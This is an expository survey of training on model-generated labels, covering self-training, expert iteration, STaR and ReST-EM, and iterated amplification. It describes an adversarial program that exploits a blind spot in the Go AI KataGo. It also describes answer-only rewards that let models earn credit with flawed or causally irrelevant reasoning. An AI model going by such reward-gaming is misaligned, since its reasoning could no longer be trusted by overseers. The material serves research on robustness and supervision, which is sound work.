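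The unlabelled collection held about 300 million photographs, many of which showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers kept only those for which a small network gave some class a probability above 0.3. For each class, they took up to 130,000 photographs with the highest probabilities, and duplicated photographs in classes that had fewer. This left 81 million different photographs.

The "noise" in the name makes the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labels a clean photograph with its whole network switched on, while the student must produce the same answer from a distorted version with parts of its network randomly switched off. Without a difference like this, the student could become a copy of its teacher. Xie and colleagues tested this on a smaller network that reached 84.0% with labels alone. Self-training raised accuracy to 85.1% with all the noise, 84.6%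 when the photographs weren't distorted, and 84.3% with no noise on the unlabelled photographs. Adding noise to the teacher as well lowered accuracy to 84.4%, because the pseudo-labels got worse.

The experiment doesn't show that machine labels are better than human ones, because the student kept every true label and added tens of millions of photographs. The study's most direct comparison is with Big Transfer, a model that used weak labels for about 300 million photographs from the same source and reached 87.5%. Big Transfer had a different design and nearly twice as many weights, so the 0.9-point difference is weak evidence about the labels.

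### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own labels can become more certain of its mistakes. Suppose it labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, with a probability of 0.6. Training on that label raises the probability it gives to "cat", both for this photograph and for similar photographs of dogs. If the experimenters discard uncertain labels, they may reject this one at first but keep it in a later round. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this feedback loop confirmation bias.

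With only 500 true labels from CIFAR-10, a network trained by plain pseudo-labelling ended with 52.4% of its answers wrong. It updated its own labels after every pass through the data. A similar network trained on the 500 labels alone got 43.6% wrong, although it had some extra help from distorted images. The pseudo-labels may therefore have made the network less accurate.

Two changes broke most of the loop. The first was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two photographs and their labels, and so discourages extreme confidence. It cut the error rate to 32.1%. The second was to guarantee a minimum number of true labels in each training batch. With only 500 true labels in the whole collection, an average batch of 100 photographs had contained about one. Putting at least 16 in every batch, together with mixup, cut the error rate to 13.7%.

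With 4,000 true labels, the plain method's error rate was already down to 11.4%, and both changes together lowered it to 6.9%. Confirmation bias is thus mostly a danger when the first teacher is poor. Hwang and colleagues' teacher started with a word error rate of 4.3%, which may be why they could replace all the labels in a single round without visible harm.

### When a student corrects its teacher

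A self-trained student can also make fewer mistakes than its labels contain. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens under certain conditions.

Two photographs are neighbours if small changes, such as shifting the image or slightly altering the pixels, can make them the same. The main condition, expansion, is that any small group of photographs from one class has many neighbours in that class. If the group makes up 5% of all dog photographs and the expansion factor is 6, its neighbourhood covers at least 30% of all dog photographs. The second condition is that photographs from different classes are rarely neighbours.

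Suppose the teacher has mislabelled some dogs as cats, and training pushes the student to give neighbours the same answer. If the student copied these mistakes, it would also have to call those dogs' neighbours cats, even though most of them have the correct pseudo-label "dog". It would then disagree with more pseudo-labels than if it overruled the teacher on the mislabelled dogs, so training favours the correct answer.

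Let *a* be the largest share of any one class that the teacher gets wrong. The theorem requires *a* to be below one third and the expansion factor to be above 3. If *c* is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/*a*, then

error(student) ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) · error(teacher) + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) · μ

where μ is the share of examples that small changes can carry into another class. With a teacher that gets 10% of every class wrong and an expansion factor of 6, *c* is 6 and the student's error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ. If the teacher's overall error is still 10% but it gets 30% of one class wrong, *c* falls to 3.33 and the guarantee weakens to 8.6% plus about 2.9μ. For the labeller that calls every beagle a basset hound, *a* is 100% and there is no guarantee at all.

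The theorem gives a good reason for Noisy Student's distorted photographs, since the distortions push the student to treat neighbours alike. But the theorem applies to an ideal student that minimises a particular loss over all possible photographs, and expansion is hard to check. Real training photographs are too far apart to be each other's neighbours, so Wei and colleagues looked for neighbours among images from an image generator. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a proof that also requires a decent first teacher. It shows that self-training can approach the best possible classifier, but only if the first pseudo-labels have an error rate below a fixed constant.

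### Accents, and the limits of confidence

These conditions may well fail for accented speech. A teacher model trained on few examples of an accent can misrecognise a sound the same way every time, so there may be few correct transcripts of similar speech to offset the error.

Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, studied English with ten African accents, using two small versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper as both teacher and student. Pseudo-labels helped on average, but less than human transcripts did. For the larger version, word error fell from 54.9% to 47.2% with pseudo-labels and to 41.0% with human transcripts. For the smaller one, it fell from 106.5% to 89.3% and 62.6%. (Word error can exceed 100% because the model also inserts words that nobody said.)

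One example shows a mistake passing from teacher to student. The teacher transcribed "has survived", spoken in an Ijaw accent, as "as a vif". In a test sentence that began "If the child survives", the student then transcribed "survives" as "is a vice", though it had transcribed the word correctly before training on the pseudo-labels. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026) shows a longer error, in which an earlier system trained with pseudo-labels dropped 20 words from the middle of a sentence and joined the two ends.

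Confidence filtering did little about this, because a teacher model can assign high confidence to a wrong transcript. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, filtering changed average word error from 89.3% to 88.7% for the smaller model and from 47.2% to 48.8% for the larger one. For Hausa speakers, it raised the larger model's word error from 58.2% to 78.3%.

The researchers had more success with a correction learned from other accents. On five accents, they trained one copy of the model on human transcripts and another on pseudo-labels, and took the difference between their weights. They then added a fraction of this difference to the weights of a student trained on pseudo-labels for the other five accents, and repeated the experiment with the two groups swapped. Average word error fell to 57.7% for the smaller model and 45.0% for the larger one. Much of the teacher's error was probably systematic,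 because a correction learned from some accents would hardly have helped with others if the mistakes had been random. But the corrected small model also beat the one trained on human transcripts, which suggests that the correction did more than remove the teacher's mistakes. The correction failed for the larger model on Hausa, where word error rose to 78.0%.

Confidence is an even worse guide when the right answer isn't among the teacher's options. He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, trained models to recognise a speaker's accent and kept only pseudo-labels with a probability of at least 0.95. One of their teachers knew six accents, none of them British or Singaporean, so it couldn't label a British speaker correctly at any level of confidence. They concluded that confidence filtering isn't enough when new recordings differ from the training data.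 They also found that a public accent classifier was 99.8% accurate on its original collection but 44.5% accurate on recordings from elsewhere. The original test included speakers from the training set, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise individual voices.

Filtering may be unnecessary when the teacher suits the recordings. In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first adapted their teacher to each type of audio with 11 to 25 hours of human transcripts, then trained a student on those transcripts plus the teacher's pseudo-labels. On company earnings calls, this lowered the student's word error from 7.19% to 6.63%, still above the teacher's 6.03%. Keeping only the most confident quarter of the pseudo-labels gave 6.92%, and every increase in the share they kept improved the result. The less confident labels were evidently accurate enough to help, but the experiment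 doesn't show that they were as accurate as the others, because filtering also reduces the amount of training data.

### Who gains from self-training

As with distillation, a better average can hide losses for some groups. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured these with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (A(semi) − A(base)) / (A(full) − A(base))

Here A(base) is a group's accuracy when the model trains on a few labelled examples, A(semi) is its accuracy when the model also uses unlabelled examples, and A(full) is its accuracy when every example has a true label. If the three are 60%, 75% and 90%, the group's benefit ratio is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or one half. A negative ratio means the unlabelled examples made the model less accurate for that group.

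On CIFAR-10 and on a set of questions sorted by topic, classes with higher initial accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, self-training kept improving accuracy on automobiles, which the model already recognised well, but accuracy on dogs stayed low. With 185 labels, and fewer for some classes, including dogs, accuracy on dogs fell. This happens because classes that the first model recognises poorly get worse pseudo-labels, and at some point the harm from wrong labels outweighs the benefit of more examples.

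Unlabelled data also helped with some groups of people more than others. The researchers trained a model on 400 labelled online comments to detect toxic ones, and sorted the test comments by the ethnic group they mentioned. The benefit ratio was 29% for harmless comments that mentioned white people, −8% for those that mentioned Black people and −14% for those that mentioned Latino people. Unlabelled data therefore made the model more likely to flag harmless comments about the last two groups as toxic. Figures based on 400 labels are probably noisy, and toxic comments about white people also had a negative ratio (−10%).

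After the researchers balanced the groups in both the labelled and the unlabelled data, one of the eight groups still had a negative benefit ratio. When they also doubled the number of true labels to 800, all eight groups gained, with benefit ratios between 4% and 25%.

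## Expert iteration: self-play in Go and model-written mathematics solutions

In self-training, the teacher labels each example in a single pass, and the student can learn its mistakes. Expert iteration instead uses a slow search as the teacher. The search improves on the learner's first choice, the learner trains to make the improved choice immediately, and the better learner then guides the next search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method for a board game. Researchers have since used versions of it to build superhuman Go programs and to improve language models at mathematics.

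### Search as a teacher

Anthony and colleagues worked with Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The learner, or apprentice, is a network that looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability. The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position. In the basic version, each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search, then plays random moves to the end and records who won. At each step before that, it picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest score:

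score(s, a) = r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c · √(log n(s) / n(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the total reward from simulations that played move a in position s, n(s, a) is the number of those simulations, n(s) is the number that passed through s, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves that the search has hardly tried. After 10,000 simulations, the search plays the move it tried most often.

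The apprentice could learn to predict that move, but Anthony and colleagues got better results by training it on the share of simulations that went to each move. Both apprentices predicted the expert's move about equally well (wrong 47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. The shares work like the soft labels in distillation. If two moves are almost equally good, the apprentice is penalized little for confusing them, so training can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

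After more training, the apprentice alone played about as well as the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games. The researchers then used it to guide the search, by adding a bonus to each move's score:

w · π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

where π(a | s) is the apprentice's probability for the move and w is 100. A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, which falls to 0.3 after 99 tries. The network therefore decides where the search looks first, and the simulated results count for more as they accumulate. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Doubling the number of simulations, which takes about as much extra time, won only 56%.

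The guided search is a better expert, so a new apprentice can learn from it, and the loop repeats. Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program was trained without human games, yet it won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. MoHex 1.0 is a former champion program with a lot of built-in Hex knowledge.

### AlphaGo Zero: human moves against self-play

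Confirmation bias is less of a danger in this loop because the rules of the game provide an outside check. If the network overrates a move, the search tries it, the simulated games tend to end in losses, and the search then chooses the move less often. The rules determine the winner correctly however badly both sides play. (Iterated amplification, which builds its improved answers from subquestions, uses a similar loop without such a check.) But the rules only determine the result of a finished game, and the training target for each move still comes from the learner's own search.

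Both kinds of signal appear in the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network outputs a probability p(a) for each move and a prediction v of the result. It starts with random weights, plays against itself with the help of a search, and trains on this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

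The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π(a) is the probability that the search gives to each move. The result comes from the rules, while π(a) is an indirect signal. AlphaGo Zero relies on its own estimates more than the Hex program did, because its search evaluates new positions with v instead of playing random games to the end. To save computation, it also resigns games that it evaluates as lost. The researchers had it play a tenth of its games to the end to keep wrong resignations below 5%.

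For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on games by amateurs from an online Go server. They then tested both on games between professionals:

| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play networks were better at predicting who would win. (One sentence in the paper reverses this second ranking, but the table of results is clear.) The self-play program also played better, beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players.

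A network trained to imitate amateurs is unlikely to play much better than they do, so the result on playing strength isn't very surprising. The two networks also differed in more than their labels. The self-play network trained on different positions, taken from 4.9 million games against itself, and it received a probability for every move, while the human-trained network received only the move played. The researchers also gave the prediction of the winner a hundred times less weight in the human-trained network, to stop it from memorising results. Producing the self-play targets also took a lot of computation, at 1,600 simulations per move.

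AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison in some ways because it used the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-written features. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 to 11. Starting from human games evidently gave no lasting advantage, although the hand-written features may have affected the result.

Even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of only 3,055 without search, compared with 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, so a gap of 2,130 points is enormous. Search still played far better than the network trained to imitate it, which may be why the network could keep improving for so long.

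### A blind spot that self-play left in place

An outside check can correct only the mistakes that come up. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network while planning its moves, but could not see the weights.

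Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

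The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to beat the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. It was still planning its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, which helps explain the low rates. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against several other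 programs.

Self-play could easily leave such a mistake in place, because both players are the same network. If the network misses a threat to its own ring, it probably also misses the chance to capture its opponent's. The rules would have exposed the mistake in any game where the capture happened, but such games must have been rare.

KataGo's developer set a small fraction of self-play games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. Each row below shows an adversary trained specifically to beat the program in that row.

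| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

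In the nine-round repair, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other's latest version. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, so the repair did make KataGo harder to beat.

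The program in the last row uses a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks in KataGo and most other Go programs. It lost in the same way, so the convolutional design probably isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may have little reason to explore. They suggest training against more varied opponents.

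### Language models that learn from their own solutions

Expert iteration for language models usually replaces the tree search with a simpler procedure. The model attempts many problems, a program filters out the attempts with wrong final answers, and the model trains on the rest. The model and the filter together form the teacher.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this loop to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and a set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, each round had four steps:

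1. The model sees ten examples with written reasoning, then writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. The filter keeps the attempts with the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The hint is then deleted, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. The original model trains on all the reasoning that survived, and the result writes the attempts for the next round.

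Without the hints, the loop learns nothing from questions that the model can't yet solve. On CommonsenseQA, the hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. When trained to give the answer directly, the same model reached 60.0% and a model 30 times its size reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers.

The experiment shows that a model can learn more from the same answer labels when it uses them to select its own reasoning. It doesn't compare model-written reasoning with human-written reasoning, because these baselines learned from final answers alone. People supplied the known answers, which provide an outside check that a majority vote lacks.

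Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to larger models and harder problems. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, the MATH collection of competition problems, and a set of programming tasks where test cases check the code. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the researchers kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. As in STaR, each round trained the original model afresh. The training maximises

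E[r(x, y) · log p(y | x)]

where p(y | x) is the model's probability of writing solution y to problem x, and r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Wrong solutions drop out, so this is ordinary training on the correct ones. An ideal student would end up with

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x)

Suppose the model solves a problem by one correct method 20% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 70% of the time. The ideal student would drop the wrong answers and keep the two methods in the same ratio, using them 67% and 33% of the time.

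The larger model's accuracy on the MATH test reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so adding rounds seems to help a little more than sampling more at the start. On the programming tasks, a second round made the model worse even though its performance on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that it was overfitting to a set of only 2,342 problems.

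### Model-written against human-written solutions

In the main experiments, models trained on their own solutions did substantially better than models trained on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because there was only one human solution per problem and up to ten from the model. They therefore ran a stricter comparison on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They trained one copy of the model on the human solutions and another on one randomly chosen model solution per problem. The copy trained on model solutions still did better.

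This meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, since the starting model, the problems and the number of solutions were the same. But it leaves out about a third of the training problems, and human solutions may be most valuable for these because the model couldn't produce its own. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat their training runs to measure chance variation. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000, so chance could matter when differences are small.

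Having several solutions per problem helps, because the full method did better than the version with only one. But that can't explain why model solutions worked better than human ones when each problem had only one solution. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to the text it already tends to write. A human solution may skip steps or use unfamiliar notation, and a model trained on it has to learn the style as well as the mathematics. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their model learned better from labels it had chosen itself.

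Singh and colleagues also trained the smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions by the larger one, again with one per problem. This also worked better than training on human-written solutions, so the text doesn't have to be the student's own. The two models may write alike because they belong to the same family, or model solutions may spell out their steps more fully than human ones. These experiments can't distinguish between those explanations.

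Much of the improvement is probably elicitation, meaning that training made the model more likely to write solutions it could already find with more tries. When the researchers gave each model several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the trained model beat the original for every number of attempts, but its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. Some of the advantage remained when the researchers took each model's most common answer from 64 attempts, with the trained model scoring 48.8% and the original 44.0%.

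### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer accepts any reasoning that reaches the correct one. For example, a student asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

In the earlier example of an ideal student, suppose the method with a 10% share is of this kind. After training, the student uses it 33% of the time, more than three times as often as before. Flawed reasoning makes up a third of the correct answers both before and after training. Repeating the loop doesn't remove it, because the filter treats both methods alike.

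Zelikman and colleagues found many correct answers with bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and simple word associations raise this to about 30%. Some of the reasoning that passed their filter stated that the answer had the property the question asked for without explaining why. When they made the model's attempts more random to get more correct answers, more of those answers had bad reasoning and the trained models were worse. On addition problems, the written working eventually became meaningless.

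Hints can cause the same problem, since a model given the answer can write an argument that only appears to lead to it. Singh and colleagues tried hints in early experiments, but left them out of their method because they substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers and incorrect reasoning.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the risk for multiple-choice questions as a formula. The probability that an attempt earns a reward despite flawed reasoning is

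P(flawed) · [(1 − λ) · s + λ/n]

where n is the number of options, λ is how much of the choice is random guessing, and s is the chance that a model with flawed reasoning picks the right option for some other reason, such as the wrong ones being obviously silly. Suppose that 40% of attempts have flawed reasoning, that these are pure guesses, and that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. With four options, 10% of all attempts are lucky guesses, which is one in seven of the rewarded ones. With ten options, it is one in sixteen. If half the choice is guesswork and s is 0.8, four options give flawed reasoning about a quarter of the rewards.

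Guo and colleagues tested how much the quality of the wrong options matters by training models on questions with one right and one wrong option. One model later scored 39.9% on ten-option questions when trained with the least tempting wrong options, and 47.0% when trained with the most tempting ones. A second model scored 49.4% and 53.2%, respectively. This fits the idea that training rewards bad reasoning when wrong options are easy to eliminate, but the researchers measured accuracy and didn't check the reasoning.

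Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning more directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and tested its reasoning in two ways before and after training. To find out whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. To find out whether the reasoning was sufficient, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times.

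Training made the reasoning less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient for it on 17. By the end of training, the reasoning hardly affected the answer on 18 tasks, so the answer was in effect settled before the model began to write. On tasks where importance and sufficiency were both low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

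Neither measure counts wrong steps, and an argument can contain a mistake even if it determines the model's answer and leads another reader to the same one. The results still show that a rising score is poor evidence of better reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. The filter in expert iteration also judges solutions only by their answers, and it removes every failed attempt from the training data. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

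Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a small set of high-quality reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, which brings back some direct supervision. The other, which needed no such examples, was to add a reward for reasoning that was important and sufficient. This improved both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward.

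## Iterated amplification: supervision built from subquestions

Iterated amplification is a loop like expert iteration, but for questions that nobody can answer or check as a whole. It needs an overseer who can split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks too large for any one person to judge, such as designing a city's transit system. They tested it on small artificial problems, where it worked almost as well as training on the true answers.

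### How the loop works

The overseer receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of the learner answers. The overseer can use that answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question, and the learner trains to give that answer directly. The learner is therefore taught by the overseer working with several copies of the learner, without anyone supplying a known answer to the original question.

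At first the learner answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the overseer can answer without help. Once it has learned those, copies of it can help the overseer answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with the learner training on those answers.

One of the test problems uses permutations. A permutation σ sends each of up to 64 items to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. The learner sees the whole permutation and has to work out where an item ends up after σ has acted on it many times. The overseer halves the number of applications:

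σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To apply a permutation σ five times, the overseer applies it twice, twice again, then once. Suppose σ sends A to C, C to F, F to B, B to E and E to D. The overseer asks a copy of the learner where A goes after two applications and gets F. It asks the same about F and gets E. It then looks up where E goes and gets D. The learner is trained to answer "D" when asked about five applications to A. The lookup is a primitive question, which always receives the correct answer.

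An overseer's time is expensive, so the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the overseer chose subquestions and combined the answers. The second model worked with copies of the learner to produce the learner's training data.

### A near match with the true answers

Christiano and colleagues used five tasks, with a hand-written program as the overseer. The last column shows how often they called that program during training.

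| Task | Question | How the overseer splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* applications? | Two moves of half the length, plus one step if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What does a function add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
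| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to a point's connected group? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with true answers. The amplified learner also trained on many examples, but models generated the answers, and the overseer only had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions. The amplified learner learned the tasks almost as fast as the supervised model, but used about twice as much computation per question because the imitator and copies of the learner first had to produce each training answer.

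Iterated amplification nearly matched supervised learning but did not beat it. The stated goal in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) was only to match supervised learning with less information.

The lookups were always right and the overseer's rules were exact, which helps explain the match. Together they gave the teacher everything needed to derive the correct answer to every question, although the learner was never given those answers.

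### How random errors compound

Suppose the learner gets 99% of depth-one questions right, meaning those with two or three applications of the permutation. A depth-two question needs two correct answers from depth one, a depth-three question needs two from depth two, and so on. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, then

accuracy at depth *d* = 0.99^(2^(*d* − 1))

This gives 98% at depth two, 92% at depth four and 85% at depth five (32 to 63 applications), the deepest level in the experiment. At depth six it would be about 72%.

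The actual learner showed a mild form of this. At each depth, the overseer with its helpers was slightly less accurate than the learner was one level down, and the learner was less accurate than the overseer it imitated. But the overseer's depth-one answers needed only lookups, so they quickly became almost perfect and gave the higher levels accurate answers to build on. Some of the overseer programs also included checks. For example, the shortest-path program tested whether the proposed first stop was next to the starting point, and gave no answer if it wasn't.

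Starting with a weaker model does much more damage. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to find a route through one room, then joined the networks' own routes to make training labels for chains of rooms. The joining rule was exact, so every wrong label came from a wrong route.

| Starting accuracy, one room | Wrong labels, 2 rooms | Wrong labels, 13 rooms |
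|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |

After twelve rounds of training, the network in the first row solved 80.9% of chains of 2 to 13 rooms, and the one in the last row solved 19.4%.

Voting can stop random errors from building up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose one move, and the system sampled answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead. If the model is right with probability *p* and votes are independent, the chance of getting all *s* moves right is at least roughly

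(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four would give 99%. The model used, GPT-4.1 mini, made fewer mistakes than that, and a lead of three was enough for a perfect solution. The errors weren't fully independent, though. The model tended to go wrong repeatedly on some moves, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted reduced the problem.

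This experiment tested execution and involved no training, and every prompt contained the correct strategy for the puzzle. If the strategy had been wrong, voting would presumably have produced a million steps that followed it correctly and still failed to solve the puzzle.

### A faulty combination rule

Suppose an overseer for the permutation task leaves out the final step for odd numbers. Asked for five applications, it gives the result of four. Asked for six, it requests three and then three more, but gets only two each time, so it again gives the result of four. In general, it gives the result for the largest power of two no greater than the number requested, so every question from 32 to 63 gets the answer for 32.

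The learner can copy this overseer perfectly and agree with it on every question, but the method is still reliable only when the number of applications is a power of two, which is true of 5 of the 62 numbers in the task. For other numbers, it may be right by luck if the permutation happens to bring an item back to the same place. More training, a larger learner or more votes would not help.

The original experiment's progress measure would not have exposed such a mistake either. Christiano and colleagues moved to larger problems whenever the learner could predict at least 85% of the generated answers, which it can do even if those answers are false. The mistake shows up only when a generated answer is checked against one obtained independently, for instance by following the permutation for five steps by hand.

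Shin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with addition. Their rule cuts two long numbers into blocks, has the model add each pair of blocks, and writes the sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, this correctly gives 33 and 77, or 3377. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33 and 105, or 33105, when the answer is 3405. The rule fails whenever a digit carries from one block to the next.

After eight rounds with this rule, the model correctly answered 33.5% of sums with 8 to 23 digits. By then 83.5% of its training labels were wrong, and 83.3% would have been wrong even if the model had added every block correctly. When the researchers discarded all examples with a carry between blocks, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

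The model trained on the filtered examples could also solve sums with carries between blocks, which the rule gets wrong. Applying the rule directly to the test sums, with the original model adding the blocks, gave only 23.2% accuracy. The trained model probably learned to carry within blocks and then did the same at other positions. The result is encouraging, but the researchers could build the filter only because they knew exactly where the rule failed.

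Filtering can also cause failures that barely affect the average score. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. The researchers built longer strings by joining two short ones and labelled each with the longer of the two runs, discarding strings in which a run crossed the join. The labels were nearly all correct, but no string contained a run longer than those in the original short strings. The trained model scored 97.6% on average, but close to zero on strings where a run crossed the join and was three digits longer than any run in either half.

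### Can real questions be split?

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the problem by using a program as the overseer, tasks that split cleanly, and primitive questions that always received correct answers. The training questions also have to cover every subquestion the overseer might ask, which was easy to arrange in these experiments but may not be elsewhere. They say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

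Proponents of iterated amplification are optimistic because it requires little. If ten copies of the learner working together do even slightly better than one, the learner can learn from their combined answers, and human organisations often do much better than individuals. Whether copies of the learner would benefit in the same way depends on how much is lost when none of them sees the whole task.

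Ought (2020) tested this with people and no machine learning. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step did. Judges' verdicts were 55% accurate with no evidence, 65% with quotations, and 69% with both quotations and subclaims. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought afterwards chose the way of combining judgments that worked best for each type of argument. With about 50 arguments, the difference between 65% and 69% is very weak evidence that subclaims helped.

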